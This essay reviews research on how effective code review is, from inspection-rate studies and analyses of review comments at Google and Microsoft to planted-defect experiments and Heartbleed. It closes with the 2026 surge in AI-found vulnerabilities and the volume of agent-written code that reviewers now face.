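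In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log their own time and defects and review their own work before testing it. Even after allowing for each programmer's ability and other features of the process, they found that review speed had a significant effect on the share of defects removed. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

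The participants checked their own code, so the study is not strictly about code review. An author knows what the code should do but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. The share is still close to the 60 percent for Basili and Selby's professional readers and the 62 percent for code inspections on IBM's Parts Returns System. All three figures come from people who read carefully and had time to do so.

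Kemerer and Paulk did not assign review speeds at random, and a programmer may slow down when a review is going well. The limit of 200 lines an hour also probably doesn't suit every kind of code, since the inspectors at Aetna prepared at more than three times that speed and still found most of the known errors.

The most specific advice on speed and size comes from Smart Bear, a company that sells review software. In 2006 it completed a ten-month study at Cisco, where 50 developers on three continents used its product, Code Collaborator, to review every change to a teleconferencing system. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. In an article about the results on CM Crossroads, a website for software developers, the company called it the largest case study of code review ever published.

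Smart Bear found that reviewers caught far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review covered more than 200 lines, and it recommends never exceeding 400. It also recommends reviewing no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000, it says, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. It concludes that a review should last no more than an hour, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour. The article also refers to other studies to support the one-hour limit, but presents no measurements of its own on how long reviewers can concentrate.

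Smart Bear had an interest in showing that review with its tool works. Its article concludes that lightweight reviews are "effective and efficient" but doesn't compare them with formal inspections. Smart Bear also admits that the article leaves out the statistical methods, and refers readers to a book for them. The limits on size and speed are plausible and less useful as advertising, but the data behind them could have other explanations.

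Suppose a reviewer finds 4 defects in a change of 200 lines and 10 in a change of 1,000. The density of defects found has halved, from 20 per thousand lines to 10. She may have missed half of the defects in the larger change, or it may have contained long stretches of simple, repetitive code with few defects. Nobody counted the defects that Cisco's reviewers missed, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right. Cisco's figures also work out to an average of 1,280 lines per review, so either its developers often ignored any such limit or a few enormous reviews inflated the total.

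It is also unclear what Cisco's reviewers counted as a defect. Smart Bear tells readers to expect about 15 defects an hour. Basili and Selby's professional readers found 3.3 an hour in small programs full of known defects. Lucent's medians work out to about one real defect for every two person-hours, and at IBM each major error in the Parts Returns code took more than three hours to find. The difference is too large for a better tool to explain. Cisco's developers probably logged many things that Lucent would have classed as style or readability.

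The study's most unusual finding was that reviewers found hardly any defects when authors had added notes for them before the review began, as happened in about 15 percent of reviews. Smart Bear considered two explanations. Authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author mentioned. Its staff read 300 of these reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and looking beyond them, and decided that the authors had caught the mistakes. The arguments show that the reviewers were paying attention, but not that the authors had already fixed the defects. Authors who write notes may also be more careful programmers to begin with.

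The evidence that the choice of reviewer matters is stronger than the evidence for any limit on speed or size, because reviewers at Lucent were assigned to units at random and nobody randomised speed or size. But it is harder for a company to act on, since years of experience barely predicted how many defects people found in Basili and Selby's study. Kemerer and Paulk provide reasonable support for reading slowly. The size of a change may matter mainly because larger changes make people read faster. At 200 lines an hour, a change of 1,000 lines takes five hours to review. A reviewer who has only one hour must skip most of it or go through it at a speed at which Smart Bear doubts anyone is reading the code.

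## 2009 to 2020: What reviewers find in everyday review at large companies

Everyday code review has moved towards changes small enough to read slowly in well under an hour. A colleague now reads the change in a web tool and leaves written comments when they have time, instead of discussing it in a meeting.

According to Bacchelli and Bird, Votta found that scheduling meetings wasted a fifth of the time a traditional inspection took from start to finish. Contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, could rarely meet because they lived far apart. Until the late 2000s, most large open-source projects reviewed code by email. An author sent a change to a mailing list, and people who knew that part of the program replied. Rigby, in *Understanding open source software peer review*, describes this as early and frequent review of small, complete changes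 by a few experts who choose what to read.

Web tools kept this way of working and made it tidier. In Microsoft's CodeFlow, reviewers get an email and attach comments to particular lines, and the author can reply in the same thread. By 2013, more than 40,000 developers had used it. CodeFlow doesn't stop an author from merging a change that nobody has approved.

Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, compared projects at Google, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD with the inspections at Lucent. The modern projects had very different cultures and deadlines but had settled on much the same practice of quick, informal review of small changes before the merge, usually by two people. Comments barely increased when more than two reviewers took part, and Rigby and Bird concluded that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects. The Lucent experiment points to the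 same conclusion, but the number of comments is a poor measure of the number of defects found.

### Review at Google

For *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, most of them Google employees, analysed the logs of about 9 million changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016. They also interviewed 12 developers and surveyed others. They left out changes that had no reviewer, so their figures can't show what share of changes went unreviewed.

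| Median | Google | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 24 | 44 at AMD, 263 at Lucent |
| Reviewers | 1 | 2 |
| Time to approval | under 4 hours | 15 to 20 hours at AMD, Chrome OS and three Microsoft products |

More than a tenth of Google's changes altered a single line. Small changes typically got a first response within an hour, and very large ones within about five hours. Most changes received no comment except the approval. When reviewers asked for corrections, one round was usually enough.

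The time Google's reviewers spent gives no sign that they were hurrying, though these figures might suggest that they only glanced at the code. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week on it, or roughly 40 minutes per change. At 200 lines an hour, the rate Kemerer and Paulk recommend, 24 lines would take seven minutes. The comparison is rough, because a few big changes probably take up much of the time and the measured time includes pauses of up to ten minutes.

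Sadowski interviewed the early employee who introduced code review at Google. The company was turning quick prototypes into lasting products, and the employee wanted to force developers to write code that others could understand. Review also made it more likely that somebody would still know the code after its author left. Finding bugs was welcome but secondary. Later developers gave similar reasons. *The Standard of Code Review* (2019), a set of notes on the study, lists education, team norms, a record of past decisions, gatekeeping and accident prevention.

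The researchers sent the survey to 98 engineers, asking about a change that a colleague had just reviewed, and 44 replied. All 44 agreed that review at Google was valuable in general. For the particular change, 24 thought the review had been a good use of their time, six disagreed, and the rest were in the middle. Only two said that the comments had found a bug.

### What the comments are about

Two bugs in 44 reviews are too few to support a general conclusion. Four research groups have sorted larger collections of review findings, and all four found that most findings were not about defects.

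Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied reviews that still ended in a meeting. Mäntylä sat in on nine of them at a company that makes engineering design software, recorded the discussions and listed 388 findings. He also collected 371 findings from 23 reviews by university students, whose grades depended partly on what they reported. He called a finding functional if the fault might make the program fail when it ran, which is what "defect" means here. When he was unsure, he labeled the finding functional. About 20 percent of the company's findings and 13 percent of the students' were functional. More than 70 percent in both groups concerned maintainability, and the rest were false alarms. Lassenius reclassified 95 findings as a check and agreed with Mäntylä on 82 percent.

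This was close to the Lucent result, where 18 percent of issues led to a fix for a real defect. In *Does the Modern Code Inspection Have Value?*, Siy and Votta (2001) had already used inspection data to argue that review might be worth keeping for maintainability alone, even if better technology made it less useful for finding defects.

At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird printed each of their 570 comments on a card with the surrounding discussion and sorted the cards into groups, defining the groups as they went. Defects accounted for 14 percent of the comments, making them the fourth largest of nine groups. The largest group, with 165 comments, was suggested improvements, such as removing unused code or making a passage easier to read. The second largest was questions and answers about what the change did and why.

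That last group makes the 14 percent look too low beside the other studies. Mäntylä counted findings, so his list would not normally include a reviewer's question or the author's reply, but both count as comments at Microsoft. If we keep only the 78 comments on defects and the 165 on improvements, defects make up 32 percent. The comparable figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of the remaining comments may also have asked for changes to the code, but the choice of what to count could easily double the result.

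Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, avoided this problem by classifying the changes that programmers made to their code during review instead of the comments. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review code, they found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. They compared successive versions of the code under review and classified 1,469 changes, rating each one twice. Functional changes made up 19 percent of a random sample from ConQAT, 25 percent of a sample of its most recent work and 31 percent of the GROMACS sample. Like Mäntylä, they counted borderline cases as functional.

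Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford's *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) is the most quoted study and the least detailed. It is a two-page summary of a talk about their experience at Microsoft. They report that about 15 percent of comments indicate a possible defect and at least half concern maintainability, but they don't say how many comments they examined or who sorted them. The 15 percent agrees with Bacchelli and Bird's figure, but both come from Microsoft, and without a description of the sample we can't tell whether the two are independent.

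| Study | What the researchers sorted | Share concerning defects |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | 388 findings from nine meetings | about 20% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | 371 findings from 23 reviews | 13% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | 570 comments at Microsoft | 14% |
| Beller and colleagues | 1,469 changes made to code during review | 19–31% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Comments at Microsoft, number not given | about 15% |

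The general pattern is well supported, since it appears in C, C++ and Java, among students and professionals, and in reviews with and without meetings. The share depends on the definition and on what researchers count, so the difference between 14 and 20 percent means very little.

### Why few defect comments need not mean few defects found

The title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* is a much stronger claim than the one in the paper's text. Czerwonka and colleagues write that reviews "often do not find functionality defects that should block a code submission". Because many changes have no such defect, that could be true even if reviewers caught most of the defects there were.

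Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post written in reply, compares the 15 percent to a statistic about smoking. Only about 15 percent of smokers get lung cancer, but smoking causes more than 80 percent of lung cancers. Likewise, few comments may concern defects even if reviewers find most of them. The post adds that if reviews had four comments on average, more than half would include one about a defect. That is a little too high. If every review had exactly four comments and each had a 15 percent chance of being about a defect, the share with at least one would be

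1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48

Even so, a practice that turned up a possible defect in nearly half of all changes would be hard to dismiss.

In inspections of IBM's Parts Returns System, only 30 percent of the errors that inspectors wrote down were major, yet the inspectors caught 70 percent of the major errors that the team counted or expected. A low share of major errors among reviewers' comments therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers miss most major errors. The 70 percent figure may not hold for reviewers at Microsoft, because it includes design inspections and IBM's inspectors went through everything in a formal meeting.

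The size of modern changes also affects the share of reviews that find a defect. Lucent's reviewers found 12 defects per thousand lines. At that rate a 24-line change would yield 0.29 defects, so most reviews would find nothing even if the reviewers were just as good. The 44 changes in Google's survey would have yielded about 13 defects if each had been 24 lines long, but there were only two reviews in which the author said a comment had found a bug. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, and some of the changes were only a word or two long. If the difference is real, either Google's reviewers miss more defects than Lucent's did or the code they review has fewer.

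Automated checks are one reason why code under review might have fewer functional defects. At the time of the study, Google's review tool ran test suites and displayed the results of 110 programs that analyse code for likely mistakes. In Mäntylä and Lassenius's study, programmers had tested their code at least briefly before the review. Mäntylä and Lassenius also compared eight sets of review data, including their own, and found that maintainability issues made up more than half of the findings in seven. One set from another study had a higher share of functional defects, and its code had passed only basic tests of whether it worked at all. Mäntylä and Lassenius think the lack of earlier testing probably explains the difference. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the studies also differed in their reviewers, programs and definitions, and nobody varied the amount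 of testing while holding the rest constant.

Bacchelli and Bird classed 65 of the defect comments at Microsoft as logical issues. Most of the defects were simple, such as an overlooked special case, a wrong configuration value, or operations carried out in the wrong order. A typical example would be an online shop's delivery rule that fails at exactly 50 dollars. Basili and Selby's testers had been better than their readers at finding defects that send a program down the wrong path, so a good set of tests should have caught many of the Microsoft defects before review. Earlier testing may explain some of the low share of defect comments, but it can't be the whole explanation at Microsoft, where these simple defects still reached reviewers.

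Authors might also write better code because they expect a colleague to read it. Developers believe this. One Microsoft manager described review as a discipline of explaining your code to your peers, and thought the process mattered more than the result. Measurements are harder to find. At IBM, programmers' error rates fell over six weeks of inspections, but the programmers were also gaining experience with the project. At Google, developers in their first year received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer. That may be because authors learn to avoid what reviewers object to, but Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers have fewer questions for authors who know the code well.

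Beller and colleagues come closest to observing the effect. Between 10 and 22 percent of the changes made during review did not respond to any recorded comment, and ConQAT's developers said that authors had made nearly all of that project's on their own initiative. Every task with such changes also had at least one that a reviewer had requested. A reviewer who sends code back may therefore prompt the author to look at it again and fix other things, which a count of comments would miss. But these changes came after review had begun. None of these studies compared authors who expect a review with similar authors who don't, which would be necessary to measure the care that authors take beforehand.

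### Understanding the change

The simpler explanation, that reviewers miss a lot, is still possible. Bacchelli and Bird favour it, and they have evidence besides the 14 percent. They watched 17 people at Microsoft review code and interviewed them afterwards. Several complained that reviewers criticise formatting because it is easy, and one senior developer had seen reviewers do this while missing security problems. Others admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs when they didn't know the code.

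The researchers believe defects are hard to find because reviewers need to understand the code to spot them. A reviewer can object to a variable's name after reading a few lines, but to spot a missing change on the checkout page, they must know that the page has its own copy of the delivery rule. Among the 873 programmers who answered a survey, 91 percent said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. They rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding.

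Czerwonka and colleagues likewise report that code authors found only 33 percent of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before. The figure rose to 67 percent by the reviewer's third time and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth. Useful comments were also rarer in changes that touched 20 or more files. These figures don't measure how well reviewers detect defects, since a useful comment may be about a name instead, but they give companies a practical way to choose a reviewer. Years of experience were a poor guide in Basili and Selby's experiment. Recent work on the same files may be a better one, and Google's tool for suggesting reviewers gives priority to people who have done such work.

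Developers could make their changes easier to understand by explaining what they changed and why, but many don't. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft survey of 911 developers in which only 26 percent said they always wrote a detailed description.

Across 973 tasks at ConQAT, the number of alterations an author made depended clearly on the size of the change but did not differ significantly between reviewers. Some of the team had worked together for more than eight years and agreed about what good code looked like. The reviewers may still have differed in how well they found bugs, because most of the alterations concerned maintainability, and two reviewers could ask for the same number even if only one of them spotted the bug. At Lucent, too, reviewers who raised many issues were not necessarily those who found real defects.

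These findings make it plausible that everyday reviewers miss many of the harder defects, but they don't measure the share of defects reviewers catch. To measure it, researchers need to plant defects or trace the bugs that users encounter after release.

### What developers want and what they get

Finding defects was the most popular reason for review in Bacchelli and Bird's surveys. Of the 873 programmers, 44 percent ranked it first and 39 percent ranked improving the code first. Some must have ranked more than one reason first, because the first-place rankings total more than 873. Among the 165 managers, the figures were 44 and 31 percent. Bacchelli and Bird contrast these rankings with the small share of review comments about defects and conclude that review does not deliver what people mainly expect from it.

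The comparison mixes importance with frequency. A developer can reasonably say that the main purpose of review is to find defects even if only one comment in seven is about one, because a single defect may do more harm than dozens of bad names. The argument is more convincing about the kind of defect that reviewers find. Managers hoped that reviewers would also catch design mistakes, but only six of the 570 comments pointed out a high-level defect.

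Google's developers had less reason to be disappointed, since the company had introduced review mainly to keep its code readable. The value of readable code depends on how long the code lasts. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues that compared two programs that did the same thing but differed in how well they were structured. Adding a feature to the worse one took 28 percent longer, and fixing errors in it took 36 percent longer. Rombach, in a similar comparison, found 36 percent for changes in requirements and 28 percent for fixing errors. These experiments show how much poor structure slows later work, but they don't measure how much poor structure reviewers prevent. Mäntylä and Lassenius conclude that companies should concentrate review on code they expect to keep changing, and that a firm delivering a one-off program to a customer might decide to skip review.

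Software can do part of this work. Only about a tenth of the maintainability issues in their study concerned layout, such as indentation, which software can mostly correct by itself. Tools for finding mistakes can help with more of the work. In *Concerns identified in code review*, Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022) studied which defects reviewers identify and where tools might save reviewers the effort. They used the word "defect" broadly and distinguished 116 types in seven open-source projects. According to *What are code reviews really good for?*, a blog post about the research, tools could have accurately detected 38 percent of the defects.

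Review also spreads knowledge among colleagues, which no tool does for them. Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers had edited or reviewed clearly more files than they had edited. Rigby and Bird had found the same in other projects. People don't necessarily understand a file they have reviewed once, so the count is an upper limit on how much they learn from review. At Microsoft, 16 of the 17 people interviewed mentioned learning as a reason for review without being asked about it, but only 8 percent of the programmers surveyed ranked it first.

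Czerwonka and colleagues mainly asked whether these benefits justify the time review takes. They reported that developers spend six hours a week on review and that a typical change waits about 24 hours to get all its approvals. The six-hour figure comes from a survey by Bosu and Carver, which Sadowski and colleagues describe as open-source developers' own estimates. Google measured an average of 3.2 hours a week from its logs, which is still 8% of a 40-hour week. Czerwonka and colleagues doubted that every change deserves the same treatment, and they wanted companies to work out where review helps most and use it more precisely.

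## 2011 to 2026: How many bugs and security flaws get past reviewers

If review keeps bugs from users, the parts of a program reviewed most thoroughly should cause the fewest problems after release. Some researchers have looked for this pattern in the records of large projects. Others have planted defects in code and counted how many the reviewers found.

### Bugs after release

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied two releases of the open-source application toolkit Qt and one each of VTK and ITK, open-source projects that process images. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the defects fixed in it during the six months after release. They also measured coverage, the share of a component's changes that were reviewed, and three signs of careless review: changes approved only by their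 author, approvals faster than 200 lines an hour, and changes that nobody discussed.

A statistical model then estimated how each measure related to post-release defects, allowing for factors such as the component's size, earlier defects and number of contributors. Lower coverage was linked to more defects in Qt 5.0 and VTK, but not significantly in Qt 5.1 or ITK. Lack of discussion was linked to defects more consistently. Among components whose changes had all been reviewed, those with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data to test.

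McIntosh and colleagues estimate that poor review coverage adds as many as two post-release defects to a component, and poor participation as many as five. Both numbers are somewhat high because the researchers rounded every prediction up to the next whole defect, so 4.1 became five.

Their counts also allow a simpler comparison without a model:

| Components with at least one post-release defect | Every change reviewed | Some changes unreviewed |
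|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 18% (222 of 1,201) | 23% (32 of 138) |
| Qt 5.1 | 11% (131 of 1,175) | 35% (56 of 162) |
| ITK 4.3 | 16% (20 of 125) | 4% (4 of 93) |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 | 9% (14 of 162) |

In Qt 5.1, components with unreviewed changes were three times as likely to have a defect as fully reviewed ones. In Qt 5.0 the difference could be due to chance, and in ITK the fully reviewed components were more likely to have a defect. After adjustment for other factors, however, there was a link between review coverage and defects in Qt 5.0 but not in Qt 5.1, so the result depends heavily on which factors the researchers adjust for.

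Unreviewed code may also be unusual in other ways. Nine Qt components that handle serial ports had many defects and almost no review. Programmers had started writing them before Qt adopted its review tool, in an experimental area with lax rules. Such code might have had many defects even with good reviewers.

*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the study, added the reviewers' expertise and again found significant links between review and quality. But *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and could not confirm that review measures help to predict defects. Its full model explained 62 percent of the variation in defects between components of Qt 5.0, compared with 61 percent when review measures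 were left out. For Qt 5.1, leaving them out lowered the figure from 66 to 64 percent. Review measures added just as little in Google's Chrome browser.

The two teams reached different conclusions partly because they applied different tests. McIntosh and colleagues mainly tested whether the link between review and defects was statistically significant. Krutauz and colleagues also measured how much worse the model became when they left review out. A real but weak link can be statistically significant and still add almost nothing to the model.

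The measures also overlap. A component that changes often tends to have many authors, many earlier defects and many reviews, so researchers have to discard some measures before fitting a model, and their choice affects which of the others look important. McIntosh's team had removed earlier defects from a model of Qt 5.0 as redundant, while Krutauz's team kept them and found them significant. Hasty review dropped out of the Qt 5.0 analysis but was one of the strongest predictors in Qt 5.1. When Krutauz's team discussed the results with McIntosh, he said he did not believe review measures could outweigh the traditional ones.

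Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how all the measures depend on one another and found no direct connection between review and post-release defects. For example, changes that drew no discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and such files go on to have more defects later.

These results don't show that reviewers fail to catch defects. Nine in ten Qt 5.0 components had no unreviewed changes, and Chrome requires review of every change, so there was little unreviewed code for comparison. Controlling for earlier defects may also hide part of the effect of review, because poor review is one cause of those defects. The studies count only defects that got past review, so they can't show what share of defects reviewers catch.

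### Experiments with planted defects

To measure the share of flaws that reviewers miss, researchers need code whose defects they already know. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. None of them found all seven known flaws. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better at finding flaws, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

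In later experiments, reviewers read code changes in a web tool, which is closer to everyday review. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) gave 50 people, nearly all of them professional developers, three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. Reviewers saw 31 lines with three defects in the small change, and 233 lines with ten defects and 490 lines with nine in the two large ones. On average, they found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent in the large ones.

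The defects in the large changes may have been harder to find, so the researchers also compared one type of mistake that occurred in both sizes, where a programmer passes two values to another part of the program in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76 percent of the time in the small change, but only 36 percent of the time in a large change that they read straight afterwards. Baum and colleagues knew how many defects there were, unlike Smart Bear in its study at Cisco, so their result is better evidence for keeping changes small.

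Speed may be part of the reason. The average times work out to about 220 lines an hour for the small change, and 520 and 1,230 for the large ones. But reviewers found 35 percent of the bugs in both large changes, despite reading one more than twice as fast as the other. Much of the code in the one they read faster had only been moved, which probably takes less time to check.

Baum and colleagues also tested how many letters people could remember while doing sums, a common measure of working memory. People with better working memory found somewhat more of the defects that reviewers can spot only by considering several parts of the code together, such as a second copy of an online shop's delivery rule on the checkout page, but no more of the other defects. Time mattered more than memory, and reviewers who spent 15 minutes longer on the three changes found about one more defect.

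Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people to review five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the reviewers. In one file, the code gave a discount only to customers above membership level 2, when levels 2 to 4 should have received it. The defect in the other file made the program overcharge for delivery to Britain.

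When the discount defect was in the first file, 61 percent of reviewers found it, compared with 36 percent when it was in the last. For the delivery defect, the figures were 52 and 43 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Thirty reviewers found neither defect. Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them didn't think a file's position had affected them.

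Fregnan and colleagues found that the odds of reviewers finding the discount defect were 64 percent lower when it was in the last file than when it was in the first. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a later study of file order, incorrectly cites this as bugs in the first file being 64 percent more likely to be found. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it. They were 34/22 for the first file and 18/32 for the last, which is 64 percent lower. Reviewers were actually 69 percent more likely to find the defect in the first file.

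Security flaws can be harder to spot than ordinary bugs, because the program may work normally until somebody attacks it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Eighty of them received a version open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text, and 65 percent found the flaw. The other 66 received a version that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, and 21 percent noticed. Both versions failed to check what a user enters, but only SQL injection has a familiar pattern that reviewers can recognise.

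The researchers then told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Among those who had missed the flaw, 13 of 28 now found the SQL injection, but only 7 of 52 found the unchecked number. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found their flaw. Some had noticed an ordinary bug in the same code and mistook it for the vulnerability.

Reviewers seldom get a warning about a specific piece of code. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of asking reviewers to look for security problems, which any company could do. The researchers planted two flaws in 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. The program could write passwords into its error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can now break.

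Of 33 people who received no special instructions, one noticed the passwords in the log and seven noticed MD5. The one who noticed the passwords worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Of 41 people the researchers asked to focus on security, 19 found the log flaw and 25 found MD5. Across both flaws, the detection rate was 12 percent without the security instruction and 54 percent with it. The paper describes reviewers who got the instruction as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that is again a ratio of odds, and the probability was about four and a half times as high.

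Checklists brought no significant further gain, even one with only seven questions written for this particular code. Asking reviewers to think about security is therefore an easy improvement, though it might make them overlook other defects. The experiment couldn't test for that because the code contained no other planted defects.

| Study | Reviewers | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmundson and colleagues | 30 | Small web application, seven security flaws | Nobody found all seven |
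| Baum and colleagues | 50 | Three changes, 22 defects | Found 59% in the small change, 35% in the large ones |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 146 | About 140 lines, one of two security flaws | 65% found SQL injection, 21% the unchecked number |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 74 without a checklist, 76 with one | 160 lines, two security flaws | Found 12% without instructions, 54% when asked to look for security problems |
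| Fregnan and colleagues | 106 | Five files, two defects | Found 61% or 36% for one, 52% or 43% for the other, by position |

A company's own reviewers might do better than this, because they know the code and can ask the author about it. They might also do worse, because the planted defects were packed much more densely than defects in most real changes, and the results leave out people who gave up. Fregnan and colleagues' results include only 106 of the 372 people who opened the experiment. For ordinary defects, the rates in the table range from 35 to 61 percent, and all but one are below the roughly 60 percent that careful readers achieved in older studies. A single average for security flaws would mean very little, because the share of uninstructed reviewers who found a flaw ranged from 3 to 65 percent depending on the flaw.

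### Heartbleed

An unchecked number also caused one of the best-known security failures on the internet. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany, wrote a feature called the heartbeat for OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The heartbeat lets two computers confirm that their connection still works. One computer sends a short message and the other sends back a copy.

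The sender also states the message's length, as a number up to 65,535. If a visitor sends the word "hello" and gives the length as 5, the server copies five characters and returns them. But if the visitor sends "hello" and gives the length as 65,535, the server returns the word along with the next 65,530 characters in its memory. Those might include other people's passwords, or the secret key that protects the site's encrypted traffic. An attacker could repeat the request indefinitely, and ordinary server logs would show nothing unusual.

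The code should have checked that the stated length fitted the message that had arrived. The technical standard for the heartbeat, which Seggelmann helped to write, requires programs to discard any message that fails this check, but he left the check out of the code in both places where it belonged. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, reviewed the change, also missed the omission, and merged the code on 31 December 2011.

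The flaw reached users in March 2012 and became public on 7 April 2014, more than two years and three months after the review. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, had found it by reading OpenSSL's code line by line. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving a testing tool.

Mehta's discovery shows that a person could find the flaw by reading the code, but it was the kind that most reviewers in the 2021 experiment missed. Every line present was sensible, and the reviewer had to notice that one was missing. Tests that used only valid messages would also have passed. A detection ratio counts Heartbleed as one missed defect, the same as a wrong discount, although Heartbleed exposed a large part of the web.

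### The flaws that AI found in 2026

Few people have the time to search finished software as Mehta did, but AI systems now do it on a large scale. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been newly recorded in 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed that many in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that it credits language models for the volume.

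Any of these flaws that were in software already in use had escaped every earlier check, including any review. A detection ratio calculated for that code a few years ago would have been too high, because the total number of flaws would not have included them.

It is much harder to say how many of these flaws reviewers should have caught. Even a low rate of misses can leave a large number of flaws if there is enough code. If Microsoft's products contain 100 million lines, 1,400 flaws would be about one per 70,000 lines, while reviewers at Lucent found 12 defects per thousand lines. The totals also don't separate carefully reviewed code from code that nobody reviewed. Some of the software is decades old, and even Microsoft's later review tool, CodeFlow, let authors merge changes without approval.

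AI systems can also do far more checking than a reviewer can. Developers at Google spent roughly 40 minutes on each change they reviewed, and a reviewer mostly sees the lines that changed. An AI system can read the whole program many times, run it and try out attacks. It may find a flaw caused by two changes made years apart, each of which looked harmless to its reviewer. Some code also becomes unsafe only after it is reviewed, such as code that used MD5 in the early 1990s, when a reviewer had no good reason to object to it.

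Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 that were marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. Most of the flaws may never do any harm, since attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities. But that share has held steady while the number of recorded vulnerabilities has more than doubled, so the number exploited has grown too. Maintainers therefore can't ignore the reports, and each fix is another change that somebody has to review.

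## 2025 to 2026: Coding agents produce more code than reviewers can read

The fixes for AI-found flaws join a queue that was already growing, because AI now writes much of the new code as well. Some of the clearest figures come from Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that over one year the average diff landed by a person grew by 105.9 percent, measured in lines of code. The number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51 percent, and they attribute more than four fifths of that rise to coding agents. Multiplying the two gives

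2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1

so each developer may be producing about three times as many lines as a year earlier.

This estimate is rough because the two figures may cover different changes. The first covers diffs that people landed, while the second may also include diffs that agents submitted or that nobody landed. One of Meta's AI tools, which does routine jobs such as deleting unused code, was landing about 3,000 diffs a week by itself. If such diffs are small and count only towards the second figure, the estimate is too high. A few very large diffs could also have raised the average size.

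Growth elsewhere has been slower. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) compares the same 261 projects in 2022 and 2026. The typical merged pull request grew from 85 to 124 lines, and the amount of code produced per author rose 40 percent. Reviewsaur sells a tool for checking that reviewers understand what they approve, so it benefits if companies worry about these numbers.

### What it takes to read 10,000 lines

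Fagan's inspectors covered 150 statements of operating-system code an hour in their meetings. At that rate, one person needs 67 hours to read 10,000 lines, and a team of four would use 267 person-hours, not counting preparation. Faster rates bring the total down, but it remains large:

| Reading rate, lines per hour | Where it comes from | Hours for 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Fagan's meetings on operating-system code | 67 |
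| 200 | Limit recommended in Kemerer and Paulk's study | 50 |
| 400 to 500 | Smart Bear's upper limit | 20 to 25 |
| 709 | Individual preparation at Aetna | 14 |

Before coding agents, Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review, enough to read 480 lines at 150 lines an hour. If everyone on a team both writes and reviews code, and each change has one reviewer, people must on average read as much as they write. With 3.2 hours each for review, the team can keep up as long as each member writes no more than 480 lines a week. If agents multiply that output by 3.1, each member needs about 10 hours a week for review, a quarter of a normal working week. If they multiply it by ten, each member needs 32 hours.

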